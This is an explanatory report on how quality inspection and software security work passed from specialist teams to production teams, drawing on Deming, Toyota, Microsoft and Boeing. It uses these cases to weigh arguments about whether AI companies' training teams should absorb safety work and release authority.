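# Security and quality engineering absorbed into mainstream engineering as precedents for AI safety

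## What it means for a production team to take over specialist work

In quality control and software security, companies first set up separate departments and later handed much of the work to the people who make the product. Some AI companies are now moving safety work closer to the teams that train their models, and defenders of the move cite the two older fields as precedents.

A production team builds and ships the product. It may be a factory line, a group of programmers or, at an AI company, the training team that produces the models. A specialist team works only on quality, security or safety and builds nothing that the customer buys. In both quality and security engineering, people separated the two kinds of team at a particular time and for particular reasons.

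### How quality and security became separate jobs

Inspection began inside production. A master craftsman checked his apprentices' goods before sale, and the big departments of early factories employed full-time inspectors who reported to the production supervisors. *A History of Managing for Quality in the United States* (Juran, 1995) traces the separation of inspection from production to Frederick W. Taylor's system of scientific management, which American factories took up from the late 19th century. Under this system, engineers planned the work, and supervisors and workers carried out the plans. Productivity rose but quality suffered, so factory managers moved the inspectors into central departments under a chief inspector, over the bitter opposition of the production supervisors. At the Hawthorne Works, which made telephone equipment for the Bell System, about 5,200 of more than 40,000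 employees worked in the quality department around 1928. The production departments there had to meet schedules, keep productivity high and maintain piecework earnings, and they left quality to the inspectors. When defective goods reached customers, upper managers in many companies asked the chief inspector why he had let them out more often than they asked the production manager why he had made them that way. Quality Magazine dates the start of the move from a separate quality group back to manufacturing staff to the era of Total Quality Management, a company-wide approach that grew up after the Second World War.

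Computer security started later, and in the military. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, date it as a distinct concern to the time-sharing computers of the 1960s. Earlier machines ran one user's program after another. Time-sharing let several people use a machine at once from separate terminals, so strangers' programs and data shared its memory. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the US National Security Agency told a computing conference that designers had to treat those programs as hostile, and that an appropriate authority had to approve the software that kept them apart. In the armed services, that authority was a security officer. A panel working for the US Air Force reported in 1972 that "tiger teams", specialists who attack a system to test it, had bypassed the controls of existing systems every time they tried.

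For a long time, security staff and developers in commercial software hardly met. Security staff ran firewalls and installed patches, and seldom saw a program before its developers had finished it. Around 2001 Microsoft had a small group, the Secure Windows Initiative, that tried to change this by advising product teams directly. *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000) describes it as a central consulting team for many products. It had trained more than 3,000 product staff in a year and answered more than 50 emails a day from colleagues asking, for instance, whether a piece of code was safe. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Howard wrote that working with development teams one at a time had gone well but "simply wasn't scalable".

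DevOps, short for development and operations, is a response to a similar split, between the people who write software and the people who keep it running. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a set of processes and tools that bring the two groups together through shared ownership, automation and rapid feedback, to shorten development cycles and speed up repairs. DevSecOps adds security from the outset. Automated checks look for vulnerabilities while developers are still building the software, and security becomes everyone's responsibility. This is usually called "shift left", because diagrams of software development run from left to right. The phrase covers two changes. A check can move earlier while specialists still run it, or it can pass to the developers who write the code. In practice, people mostly mean both.

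### Absorption and the four parts of a duty

Absorption here means the transfer of a specialist team's technique to production teams, along with some or all of the duty that goes with it. That duty has four parts, each of which can move without the others: the task (doing the work), accountability (answering for the result), release authority (the power to delay or stop a product's release), and upkeep (keeping the technique current as products, threats and knowledge change).

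A hypothetical payment software company has sixty developers and a security team of four. The security team owns a scanner, a program that searches source code for one well-known mistake, which is putting text typed by a customer straight into a database command. An attacker can exploit this mistake by typing in a command of his own. Every Thursday the security team runs the scanner over the week's code, throws out the false alarms and sends the remaining findings to the developers. If a serious finding is still unresolved on release day, the head of security can hold the release.

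Now the company builds the scanner into the developers' own tools. It runs whenever a developer submits a change, and the developer reads the warnings. So far, only the task has moved to the developers.

Once a development team has taken over security work, the person the chief executive calls after a break-in shows who is accountable for it. If she calls the development manager, accountability has moved with the work. If she still calls the head of security, the security team is answering for work it no longer does, much as Juran's chief inspectors answered for goods that other people had made.

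Release authority in this company depends on who can override the scanner when it blocks a change with a serious finding. If only the security team has that permission, it has kept its authority and now uses it on each change instead of once per release. If the development manager can override the block, the authority has moved to him, regardless of the written policy.

Upkeep is easy to overlook. Suppose that a year later the developers switch to a new database library. The old rules do not match the new library's commands, so the scanner finds nothing, and its empty report looks the same as a report on good code. The developers assume that the security team writes new rules, but the security team stopped reading the results a year ago and does not know about the new library, so neither team updates them.

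Microsoft had two real scanners that differed in this way. PREfix, which looked for errors by simulating a program's execution, needed powerful hardware and deep expertise. PREfast was smaller, and individual developers ran it on their own code before submitting it. Howard explains that when a coding defect caused a vulnerability, specialists analyzed the defect and added it to the company's auditing tools. Developers therefore took over the task of running the simpler scanner, while central specialists still did much of the upkeep.

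Microsoft later built a process on a similar division of work. Under the process described in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005), product teams identified likely threats to their software, scanned and reviewed their own code, and tested it. The central team wrote the requirements, trained the engineers and carried out a Final Security Review before release. It is harder to say who had authority over release. No covered product could ship without the review, but the review gave the product team and top management a picture of how well the software would withstand attack, rather than simply a pass or fail, so much depended on what managers did with the finding.

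A company can also move specialists to another division without changing what they are responsible for. In 2014 Microsoft put its central security and privacy group, Trustworthy Computing, inside the division that built its cloud products. The group's head, Scott Charney, wrote in Microsoft's *Looking Forward* that the group would keep company-wide responsibility for the security lifecycle, while its privacy functions went to engineering and legal policy organizations. An organization chart is therefore weak evidence of who holds which responsibilities.

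### How a model is trained, and where safety work comes in

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers and a procedure that uses them to predict how a text continues. Training sets these numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, a program feeds the network an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the word or word fragment that follows, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. After trillions of predictions, the network can continue almost any text fluently, whether it is a threat or a recipe, because nothing in pretraining favors one over the other.

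The next stages are called post-training. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment, describes post-training as refining a model for specific tasks and reports that capability improvements increasingly come from it. Developers commonly begin by training the model on examples of good answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to the same request, a scoring method rates them, and the program adjusts the model's numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from an automatic test, such as whether a piece of code runs, from human ratings, or from written rules. The same procedure can therefore make a model better at programming and less likely to explain how to make a poison. A training team, in the sense used here, handles these later stages as well as the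 first.

Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. Several techniques that safety researchers developed or borrowed for this purpose are now ordinary steps in producing a model. In learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful behavior out of a model so that developers can correct it. Rule-based rewards act on the model during post-training by scoring its answers against written rules, yet TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) lists them alongside tests for dangerous capabilities among the responsibilities of OpenAI's departing head of safety systems.

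Some safety work happens after training. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage. A production team could also take over a filter that screens a finished model's answers, but it would be the team that runs the product rather than the one that trains the model.

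### The argument from precedent and the argument from independence

People who appeal to the precedents rarely spell the argument out. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives it in a few lines, in an article about a press report, which OpenAI disputes, that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team. Dividing the work among the teams that build the systems puts analysis next to engineering, and many security organizations have done likewise and called it an improvement. In full, the argument from precedent runs as follows:

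1. Product quality and software security improved when production teams took over work that specialist teams had done.
2. They improved because of the transfer.
3. Alignment work resembles quality and security work in the respects that made the transfer succeed.
4. Therefore training teams should take over alignment work.

The second premise is needed because quality and security might have improved in the same years for some other reason, such as better tools or tougher competition. The third applies the result to a new field, so its defenders have to say in which respects AI safety resembles quality and security. One is the number of specialists available. David Weston, who directed operating-system security at Microsoft, wrote in the company's retrospective that a company can never hire enough security engineers to secure its products that way. Another is knowledge. Weston also thought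 that good security takes engineering expertise, which attacking the software cannot replace, and TNW similarly says of AI that the people closest to the models are not the ones who write the risk assessments. On this view, a central team can accumulate warnings that nobody acts on. Defenders can also point to relations between the groups. After the leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future and more capable systems, quit in May 2024, several AI safety experts told The Information that walling such a team off from other researchers can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". OpenAI's research chief has since defended putting safety under research, arguing that this lets safety concerns influence decisions earlier.

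The rival argument starts from incentives:

1. A training team answers for delivering capable models on schedule, and this aim sometimes conflicts with delaying or changing a model for the sake of safety.
2. Where the two conflict and the evidence is unclear, people who answer for the schedule tend to settle the doubt in favor of release, even if they are honest and competent.
3. A specialist team that does not answer for the schedule, and that holds release authority, can correct this tendency.
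4. If training teams take over all four parts of the duty, no such specialist team remains.
5. The errors that it would have caught are serious enough to outweigh the benefits of doing the work closer to training.
6. Therefore training teams should not take over the whole duty, and release authority at least should stay with a separate team.

The conclusion is compatible with a training team doing the task and even much of the upkeep. It contradicts the argument from precedent only if "take over" in that argument means taking over all four parts, and the argument's defenders do not always make clear whether it does.

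Quality control provides a precedent for the first two premises. During the shortages after the Second World War, American manufacturers put delivery dates ahead of quality, and according to Juran the habit lasted long after the shortages ended. Companies responded by raising the rank of the quality department, partly so that it could resist that habit. The third premise concerns leverage. According to TNW, critics of OpenAI's 2026 reorganization argue that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product than one with its own reporting line. Although Microsoft handed much of the work to its product teams, it too wanted someone from outside them to do the final review. Separation also makes it easier to establish afterward who decided what. TNW notes that under OpenAI's earlier structure, a named team was responsible for judging whether a model had reached a critical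 threshold, and regulators, reporters and OpenAI's staff could point to that team.

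## Deming's case for making quality the production line's responsibility

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician, taught quality control in Japan from 1950, and Japanese manufacturers named an annual prize after him. His book *Out of the Crisis*, published in the 1980s when American companies were losing customers to Japanese ones, gave managers fourteen points of advice. People who want to move quality work from inspectors to the production line usually cite the third point. In the Deming Institute's wording, it begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality", then tells managers to remove the need for mass inspection by building quality into the product.

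Deming wanted companies to improve production first and reduce inspection only as they came to need less of it. He did not ask them to abolish it. *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (Deming, 1975) mentions a company that lowered its defect count by getting rid of eight out of ten inspectors. Deming remarked that this works only until the defective goods come back with claims. Boeing cut back inspections in its aircraft plants decades later. Deming also allowed for exceptions, such as making complex integrated circuits or doing a bank's calculations, where some mistakes are unavoidable but intolerable, so somebody has to sort the good from the bad.

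### The four premises

Deming's first premise is that a finished part's quality, good or bad, is already set when an inspector picks it up. He credited the idea to Harold Dodge, a pioneer of sampling inspection, who said that you cannot inspect quality into a product. The premise alone proves little, since an inspector who finds a bad part still keeps it from the customer.

The second premise is that sorting leaves the cause of the defects in place. A factory that only scraps or repairs its bad parts will keep making them at the same rate. Deming thought that a company that routinely inspected everything to improve quality was in effect planning to make defects. Parts awaiting repair also tend to pile up until production runs short and uses them unrepaired. Inspection can still help if somebody uses the results to study the process. Hunter, in *Inspection is too late*, describes using them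 to notice that a process has changed and to check whether an attempted improvement worked.

Third, inspectors who share a job rely on each other. Deming describes a critical part that needed five inspectors' signatures. The first inspector examined it, and the others signed because they assumed that he had. A printing company had every proof read eleven times and still sent out work full of errors, because each reader trusted the other ten. Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate* calculates that three inspections in a row, each catching 85% of defects, should together catch 1 − 0.15³, or 99.7%, but this holds only if the second and third inspectors look as hard as they would alone, and Deming's inspectors did not. For critical clerical work, he recommended that two people each do the whole calculation without seeing the other's results, and that a machine compare the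 answers.

The fourth premise is that most defects come from the system, meaning the design, materials, machines, training and working conditions that managers choose. In 1975 Deming attributed 85% of problems to the system, and the Deming Institute quotes a later estimate of his of 94%. Both were rough estimates from his consulting experience. At a small shoe manufacturer he described, operators spent much of their time rethreading rented sewing machines. The owner blamed their inexperience and carelessness. But every operator on every machine had the same trouble, and a few tests traced it to cheap thread the owner had bought, which the operators could not have replaced even if they had known it was the cause.

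If managers cause most defects, a company that holds its workers accountable for all of them repeats the mistake Juran described, of blaming the chief inspector for goods that other people had made. Deming wanted workers to take over monitoring their own process and to answer for the faults they could correct. He held managers accountable for the rest, and thought they had been avoiding that responsibility by handing quality to a quality control department.

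### How a control chart moved the task

To divide accountability in this way, a company must distinguish the two kinds of fault. Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had invented the control chart for this purpose in the 1920s. It plots measurements of a process over time between two limits calculated from the process's own output. Deming attributed variation that affects everybody in the system to "common causes", and variation that comes from one worker, machine or event to "special causes". While the points scatter at random between the limits, only common causes are at work. A point outside the limits signals a special cause, which the worker can usually find.

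Deming (1971), in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, charts a week's work by 20 people who did the same operation and averaged 2% defective items. Suppose that each of them made 500 items:

- The average number of defective items per person is 500 × 0.02 = 10.
- The standard deviation, which measures how far chance alone typically moves the count, is √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 3.1.
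- Shewhart's limits lie three standard deviations either side of the average, at 10 ± 9.4, or roughly 1 and 19.

A worker with 16 defective items and one with 5 are therefore both within the range that chance produces. Reprimanding the first and giving the second a prize would treat luck as performance. The reprimand could also do harm, because a conscientious worker who adjusts his machine after every bad result adds variation. A worker with 22 would be outside the range and have reason to look for a problem at his own station. In Deming's chart all 20 workers were within the limits, so only management could bring down the 2% defect rate.

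Inspectors had compared finished items with a specification, often hours later and in another department. With a chart, a worker could measure a few items at the machine and act before making more bad ones. Deming thought that most workers could plot their own charts, because plotting took only simple arithmetic. Management, however, had to introduce the charts and keep supporting them. Somebody also had to recalculate the chart's limits after a change of machine or material, which this report counts as upkeep.

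Deming's figures from a trucking company show how the division worked in practice. Its 150 drivers averaged 4.1 recorded mistakes each in a year, such as leaving a carton behind, for a total of 617. The company sent the same warning letter after every mistake. Deming calculated an upper limit of 12 mistakes per driver, and the seven drivers at or above it accounted for 18% of the total. He attributed about half of all the mistakes to the system, and suggested studying the 102 most careful drivers to learn how they avoided mistakes. The seven drivers at or above the limit did differ from the rest, but they turned out to have harder routes or unusually high mileage, so the company needed to investigate the cause before blaming them.

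### When to inspect everything and when to inspect nothing

Deming also gave a rule for deciding whether to inspect parts before they go into a product. The rule uses the cost of inspecting one part (k1), the cost of a defective part that gets through (k2), and the fraction of parts that are defective (p). The cost k2 covers taking the product apart, repairing it and testing it again.

Without inspection, the average loss per part is p × k2, where p is the fraction of parts that are defective and k2 is the cost of a defect that escapes. With perfect inspection, the loss is k1, the cost of inspecting one part. (The company has to replace a bad part in either case, so that cost cancels out.) Inspection is therefore cheaper when p is greater than k1/k2. The company should inspect every part above that break-even rate and none below it. If an inspection costs $1 and an escaped defect costs $500,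 the break-even rate is 1/500, or 0.2%. If an escaped defect costs $50,000, the rate falls to 0.002%, or one part in 50,000.

Inspectors miss some defects, and Deming estimated that people who check paperwork may find only half of the errors, or two thirds at best. If inspectors catch a fraction c of the defects and raise no false alarms, the average loss with inspection becomes k1 + (1 − c) × p × k2, and the break-even rate rises to k1/(c × k2). If they catch half of the defects, the break-even rate doubles, to 0.4% in the first case and 0.004% in the second. The table gives the average cost per 1,000 parts when each inspection costs $1.

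| Defect rate | Cost of an escaped defect | No inspection | Perfect inspection | Inspection that catches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $500 | $500 | $1,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.3% | $500 | $1,500 | $1,000 | $1,750 |
| 0.001% | $50,000 | $500 | $1,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.1% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $1,000 | $26,000 |

In the second row, imperfect inspection reverses the decision. In the last row, the company should certainly inspect, but it still loses $26,000, nearly all of it from defects that the inspectors miss. To reduce that loss, it needs better inspectors or a better process.

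Deming recommended checking every transaction at a New York bank, where checking a transaction cost 25 cents, correcting an error later cost $500, and at least one transaction in 1,000 contained an error. The break-even rate was one error in 2,000 transactions. The case for checking was weaker than he made it look, because if the checkers find only half the errors, the break-even rate rises to one in 1,000, and at that error rate checking only just pays for itself. In his best-known example, a television manufacturer was needlessly testing every incoming circuit at 30 cents each. Only about 1.5 circuits in 10,000 were bad and a later repair cost $30, so the testing added $17.76 to the cost of a set with 60 circuits, almost a tenth of what the set cost to make.

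The simple rule applies to one kind of part from a stable process, and it assumes that a final test will reveal any bad part that got through. Even when the rule calls for no inspection, the buyer must still inspect often enough to know that the supplier's process remains stable, as SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) points out. Complex products are also more likely to fail than single parts, because each part adds its own chance of failure. If a car trunk has 70 welded joints, each with a one in 2,100 chance of failing, about one trunk in 30 will leak.

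For unstable processes, Deming recommended rules by Joyce Orsini, who had written a dissertation on the problem. If an escaped defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, the company inspects every part. If it costs between 10 and 1,000 times as much, the company tests a sample of 200 from each batch and inspects the rest only if it finds a defect. If it costs less than 10 times as much, the company does not inspect. At $500 per escaped defect, the company would take samples, and at $50,000 it would check every part.

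High stakes also make it hard to confirm that defects are rare enough to justify stopping inspection. To be 95% confident that a process produces fewer than one defect in 50,000 parts, a company would have to inspect about 150,000 parts and find no defects. The company may also not know what an escaped defect costs. Deming conceded that repairs are only a small part of the cost of a defect that reaches a customer, and that nobody can estimate the business lost when that customer complains to others.

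Emmanuel Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems and inspection technology, tested the rule on several manufacturing cases. The factories' practice agreed with the rule, and full inspection saved money where the rule recommended it. Deming's larger goal was to improve each process until full inspection could stop, but in several of the cases the factories did not reach it over a long period and had to keep inspecting everything indefinitely. Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, likewise notes that final inspection and testing never completely disappeared, even in the car industry, which still tests its engines.

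### What the specialists kept

Deming's plan gives specialists less routine checking and more influence over method. A leader in statistical methods reports to top management, chooses which problems to work on, and may ask about any activity in the company, with a right to truthful answers. Statisticians in the divisions answer to the division head for their daily work and to the statistical leader for its technical quality. Deming took the arrangement from the US Census Bureau, where Morris Hansen had introduced it around 1940. There the central statistician had the final word on statistical matters, and promotion depended on technical merit, so nobody could advance by defending a bad procedure that the division head liked. Deming compared the plan to the way a factory's financial controller answers to both the plant manager and the company's chief financial officer.

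Of the four parts of a duty, the line took over the task and some of the accountability, while the center continued to maintain the methods. The statistical leader's power came from access, teaching and assessing other statisticians, and had little to do with stopping shipments.

Joseph Juran held that a company can hold a worker accountable only if the worker knows what the job requires, can see how the work is turning out, and has the means to correct it. If any of these is missing, management is responsible for fixing the defect. Juran wanted operating managers to plan and control quality in their own departments, with specialists training and advising them and auditing the results.

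Armand Feigenbaum of General Electric, who popularized the phrase "total quality control" in the 1950s, argued for a central department devoted solely to quality. It would plan the controls, measure the results and make sure that the other departments did their part. He agreed that design, purchasing, production and sales all affect quality, but warned that when quality is everybody's job it can become nobody's. Deming also accepted that quality might be everybody's job, but he stressed that people at every rank needed statistical rules for deciding when to act and what kind of action to take. Feigenbaum's department was meant to keep a company from neglecting such rules once it had them.

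### Stopping the line at Toyota

Toyota gave its factory workers the authority to stop the production line. Under the system that the engineer Taiichi Ohno developed after the Second World War, a worker who notices a defect, or cannot finish a step properly, pulls a cord or presses a button. A light shows the team leader where the problem is, and the line stops unless the two of them solve it before the car reaches the end of that station. In a conventional car plant of the time, managers decided whether to stop the line, and workers let faulty cars go on to a repair area at the end.

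A Toyota worker can therefore stop production without first persuading a manager that the defect matters. According to the argument from independence, people who are responsible for the schedule will settle doubts in favor of continuing. Toyota reduced the pressure to continue by sending help at once and treating a stop as a chance to find the cause. The arrangement depends on Deming's eighth point, which was to drive out fear, because workers whose managers reprimand them for pulling the cord will soon stop pulling it.

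Workers' authority to stop the line is also narrower than the authority to release a product. They can stop the line, usually for a few minutes, for faults visible at one station. A design error that affects every car in the same way may look normal at each station, and senior managers still decide whether to sell the model.

Japanese companies also involved workers in changing the system, mainly through quality control circles, groups of four to eight who studied problems in their own area. Deming put their membership at 3 million in 1975. He described the circles as partly decentralizing management's responsibility, which made them an exception to his usual division between workers' faults and managers' faults. Inspection continued despite these changes. Shigeo Shingo, a Japanese production expert who worked with Toyota, argued that statistical control could not eliminate defects by itself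 and that factories also needed other kinds of inspection.

### Whether total quality management improved results

American companies adopted many of these ideas in the 1980s as total quality management, or TQM. The best evidence on whether they gained from it comes from comparing them with similar companies that had not adopted it.

Hendricks and Singhal (1997), in *Does Implementing an Effective TQM Program Actually Improve Operating Performance?*, used quality awards as a sign that a program was effective. They followed winners from six years before their first award to three years after it. Over those ten years, the mean change in operating income was 107% higher for the winners than for the control companies, and the median change was 48% higher. For sales, the mean change was 64% higher and the median 24% higher. The medians are the better guide to a typical winner, because a few very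 successful companies can raise the mean. The evidence that winners controlled costs better was weak. Winners also added more staff and assets than the controls, so part of the extra income may have come from growth.

According to Quality Digest, this research covered nearly 600 award winners, three quarters of them manufacturers. All were publicly traded, and the controls were of similar size and faced similar economic and competitive conditions. Award judges may pick companies that are already doing well, but share prices provide partial evidence against this explanation. In Hendricks and Singhal's *The Long-Run Stock Price Performance of Firms with Effective TQM Programs* (2001), winners did no better than the controls during five years of implementation, then outperformed them by an average of 38% to 46% over the next five, depending on the control group. If the winners had been stronger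 companies all along, some of that advantage should have appeared earlier, unless share prices already reflected their strength.

*The Effects of Total Quality Management on Corporate Performance* (Easton and Jarrell, 1998) compares 108 companies that began TQM between 1981 and 1991 with estimates of how each would have performed without it. The companies were chosen because they had adopted TQM, not because they had won awards, which reduces the problem of studying only successes. Accounting results and stock returns both improved, and the improvement was consistently stronger in companies with more advanced TQM systems. TQM could have caused this pattern, but because companies chose whether to adopt it, the pattern would also appear if well-run companies were better at introducing TQM and at everything else.

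The larger difficulty for the argument from precedent is that TQM was a bundle of changes. Reshef's *So, Is It Really TQM* reports that Easton and Jarrell counted a company as having TQM if its management system substantially addressed the criteria of the Baldrige Award, the US national quality prize. Those criteria range from leadership to customer satisfaction, and a company could meet them whether it moved a lot of inspection to the line or only a little. The studies support the premise that quality programs brought benefits, but they cannot show how much of the benefit came from transferring specialists' work to production teams.

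Winning a quality prize did not guarantee success either. By the mid-1990s Kolesar could cite press reports of Baldrige and Deming prize-winners in serious business trouble, as well as Florida Power and Light, which had ended its quality program. Many other companies adopted TQM in name only and never came close to winning an award. Hendricks and Singhal's figures therefore describe companies whose programs had already won awards, and a company just starting a program should expect weaker results.

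## Removing the separate checker: Microsoft's testers and Boeing's inspectors

Two later cases show more directly than the TQM studies what happens when a company makes the people who build a product responsible for checking it. In 2014 Microsoft abolished the separate job of writing software tests, and from about 2017 Boeing removed thousands of inspections from its assembly lines.

A check is independent when the checker neither did the work nor is responsible for finishing it on time. A teammate who didn't do the work meets only the first condition, because they share the deadline.

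People who want to remove independent checkers often conflate the claim that makers should check their own work with the claim that nobody else needs to. Deming and Toyota both accepted the first claim. The usual arguments for it (faster feedback, more care from the person responsible) don't support the second, since an inspector can still remeasure a gap that a mechanic has measured. The second claim needs evidence that the extra check catches too little to justify its cost, which is the comparison in Deming's inspection rule. But a company saves inspectors' wages only by acting on the second claim.

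### Microsoft merges its developers and testers

Microsoft's testers were programmers, titled software development engineers in test. They wrote code to test other people's code and seldom wrote any that customers used. Gergely, in *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)*, recalls that two developers to one tester was a common ratio until about 2014. His team at Skype, which Microsoft owned, had twelve developers and six testers in 2012. Business Insider's *One of Satya Nadella's key changes at Microsoft could be backfiring* puts the ratio at Microsoft at around one to one.

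He gives several reasons for merging the roles. A developer would finish a feature and pass it to a tester, who would find a bug the next day. The developer would fix it a few days later, and the tester would find another. Some developers wanted to leave even the smallest tests to the testers, although these tests depend closely on the code they test. The testers had spent months on a system for testing the whole product, and it was running two weeks after the developers joined in. Some developers looked down on the testers, who knew they would have better careers if they became developers.

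In early 2014 Gergely joined a Skype team that released a new version every day. Its managers had quietly dropped the distinction between its six developers and three testers. The former testers still mostly tested, but they also built features, often alongside a developer, and pointed out unusual cases he had not considered.

Microsoft formally retired the role in the middle of that year, a change that became known as combined engineering. The same engineers now wrote each feature and its tests, and were responsible for both. Microsoft was following the example of Bing, its search engine, where developers had taken over the automated tests while other staff still tried out the product as a user would. In July Microsoft also announced that it would lay off 18,000 of its 127,000 employees. Most of the cuts fell on the Nokia phone business, but Gergely reports that they included many testers,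 and that Microsoft lost their knowledge. A source told Business Insider that the dedicated testers who stayed worked on whole products and cloud services instead of single features, so Microsoft had not fully accepted the claim that nobody else needs to check the engineers' work. Critics complained in 2015 that its products felt unfinished, but they objected more to the speed of the change than to the idea.

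### How one cloud team replaced its tests

The most detailed account comes from Brian Harry, who ran Visual Studio Team Services, an online service for software teams that Microsoft later renamed Azure DevOps. His group merged its developers and testers in about 2015. Harry explains in Microsoft's *How we approach testing VSTS to enable continuous delivery* (2017) that testers had built up tens of thousands of tests over eight years. Many of these tests operated the product through its screens or typed commands, as a user would, so a cosmetic change could break them. A full run took most of a day. Identifying the false failures took many more hours, and repairing the tests that a legitimate change had broken took days or weeks.

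The group set out to replace all of these tests with new ones in four layers, most of them in the two layers with the smallest and fastest tests.

| Layer | What the test covers | When it ran in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A piece of code alone, with nothing installed | With every change a developer submitted |
| L1 | The same, but with a real database | With every change a developer submitted |
| L2 | An installed copy of the service, with some parts simulated, such as the login | Repeatedly through the day |
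| L3 | The live service | Only a few existed, with no settled schedule |

By mid-2017 the group was running about 45,300 tests some 450 times on a typical working day, or roughly 20 million test executions. Some tests failed at random, which was a problem because developers learn to ignore tests they do not trust. To find these tests, a program reran the L2 tests around the clock on code that had already passed them, switched off any that failed and filed a bug report for each. In the first few three-week work periods it filed 170 reports, which engineers resolved in an average of 3.75 days. A small share of the failures were caused by faults in the product itself.

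All this took more than two years. In some work periods it was most of a team's work, and after 18 months Harry himself began to press for an end date. He wrote in 2017 that the group was starting to see better quality, agility and engineer satisfaction. But he was reporting on his own project, and he gave no before-and-after counts of defects that reached customers. He also granted that separate testers had brought some advantages, including a clear budget for testing and a career for people who were good at it.

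The group also changed how it released software. It sent new versions to one set of customers after another and could switch individual features on and off. Harry thought these practices could not really be separated from the testing, and that his plan to test on the live service depended on staged releases. His account is good evidence that developers can take over writing tests. It is weaker evidence that a team can do without separate testers, because this team first spent two years replacing what the testers had built, and by the end it could get a fix to customers within a day or two.

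### Windows and the deleted files

Windows was a harder case because Windows 10 ran on more than 700 million devices in 2018, with 16 million combinations of hardware and drivers. Development teams had taken over basic functional testing, which checks that each feature does what it should, while central teams still validated the system as a whole. Microsoft's *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018) lists other sources of information about faults: outside laboratories, employees who ran unfinished versions on their own machines, diagnostic data from customers, and volunteers called Windows Insiders who tried new versions early.

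In October 2018 Microsoft withdrew a major update a few days into its release, because some users had lost everything in their Documents folders. Insiders had spotted the bug beforehand, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains how it will improve quality assurance*. Microsoft resumed the release in November.

Microsoft's overall measures of quality had been improving. Calls and chats to customer service had fallen for three years while the number of users rose, and customers had rated the previous update higher than any earlier version of Windows 10. These figures could improve despite the fault because a rare failure barely changes an average, even when it is severe. *Data, insights and listening to improve the customer experience* (Liles and Mauceri, 2019) describes a release dashboard with just over 1,000 measures. One tracked how often the browser failed to open a new tab,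 and passed if the rate was 0.15% or less. If a different fault erased files in 0.01% of upgrades, it would be well within a limit of this size, yet on 700 million devices it would destroy the files of 70,000 users. Microsoft seems to have recognized the problem, since it began letting users mark how severe a fault was when they reported it.

The episode does not prove that removing testers caused the fault, and one bad update is little evidence of whether serious faults became more common after 2014. People had already reported the fault, but Microsoft failed to act on the reports in time. A separate test team might have pursued them, since that would have been its job, but it might also have overlooked a few reports among thousands. An Ars Technica article, which the blog In Retrospect summarizes, instead blames the way Microsoft developed Windows. Microsoft spent most of each release's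 development time merging new features into the main product and testing them there, whereas modern practice is to merge and test continuously. Under Microsoft's process, separate testers would also have had to test late and in a hurry.

By March 2019, Windows leaders were meeting several times a week to review the dashboard, starting with the areas furthest below target. The engineers responsible had to explain each shortfall and say when they would fix it, and a serious fault could stop a version from going to the next group of users. Developers had therefore taken over much of the testing and had to answer for the results, but people above the individual teams still decided what to release. This description is more than seven years old and is a poor guide to how Microsoft tests Windows in 2026.

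### Boeing lets mechanics verify their own work

Assembling an airliner takes tens of thousands of separate jobs, and at Boeing an inspector formally signed off each one. In *Boeing revamps quality control*, Gates (2019) reported that the company had just over 3,000 inspectors in the Seattle area. It planned to cut about 450 of these positions that year and perhaps as many again in 2020, and to move the inspectors to other work, according to the article. The head of quality, Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, had worked for Ford and Toyota. He wanted mechanics to be responsible for their own work, with inspectors checking one part in 100 or one in 1,000.

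Parts of the plan followed Deming's order, improving the process before reducing inspection. Mechanics joining the wing of a 787 to its body had measured small gaps by trial and error and written the results in a ledger. A new electronic probe measured the gaps and sent the readings directly to the shop that made pieces to fill them. Inspectors kept checking every aircraft until the data showed few defects, then moved to occasional checks.

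Gonzalez-Beltran's general argument was weaker. He said that inspections were at best 87% effective, which is a reason to improve on inspection but does not show that the company can drop it. If mechanics leave 100 defects, inspectors that good miss 13. Without inspectors, better tools and the mechanics' own checks would have to remove at least 87 of the 100 to do as well. An internal document for managers gave another motive, that mechanics who verified their own work would not have to wait for an inspector.

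Boeing also justified removing inspectors by pointing to the defect records they wrote, which showed 20% fewer defects per aircraft in 2018 than in 2017. Several inspectors said that managers had pressed them to get defects fixed without recording them. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had confirmed a complaint that workers reworked wiring after inspectors had accepted it, without recording the rework. Boeing called such cases isolated. If they were common, recorded defects could have fallen even if actual defects had not. One inspector expected more defects because experienced mechanics were leaving and many of their replacements were almost new to the work.

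The machinists' union counted 14,300 inspections on each 737 MAX before the cuts and about 11,000 by 2019 (Tully, 2024, *Boeing braces for battle—with its own union*).

### The regulator's objections and what Boeing restored

The FAA had been objecting for years, in letters that appear in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee’s Inquiry into Boeing’s Safety and Quality Practices* (2024). In November 2017 the FAA told Boeing that it could not replace physical inspections with "verifications" that relied on data, or let people without the right training accept finished work. In May 2021, after complaints from the union, the FAA found that Boeing had no process for deciding which mandatory inspections it could justify removing, and had given inspection authority to production workers without the necessary training or certification.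 The FAA also ruled that quality staff could not accept a test of an aircraft's systems from the paperwork alone, because they could not know whether the data was accurate without seeing the test.

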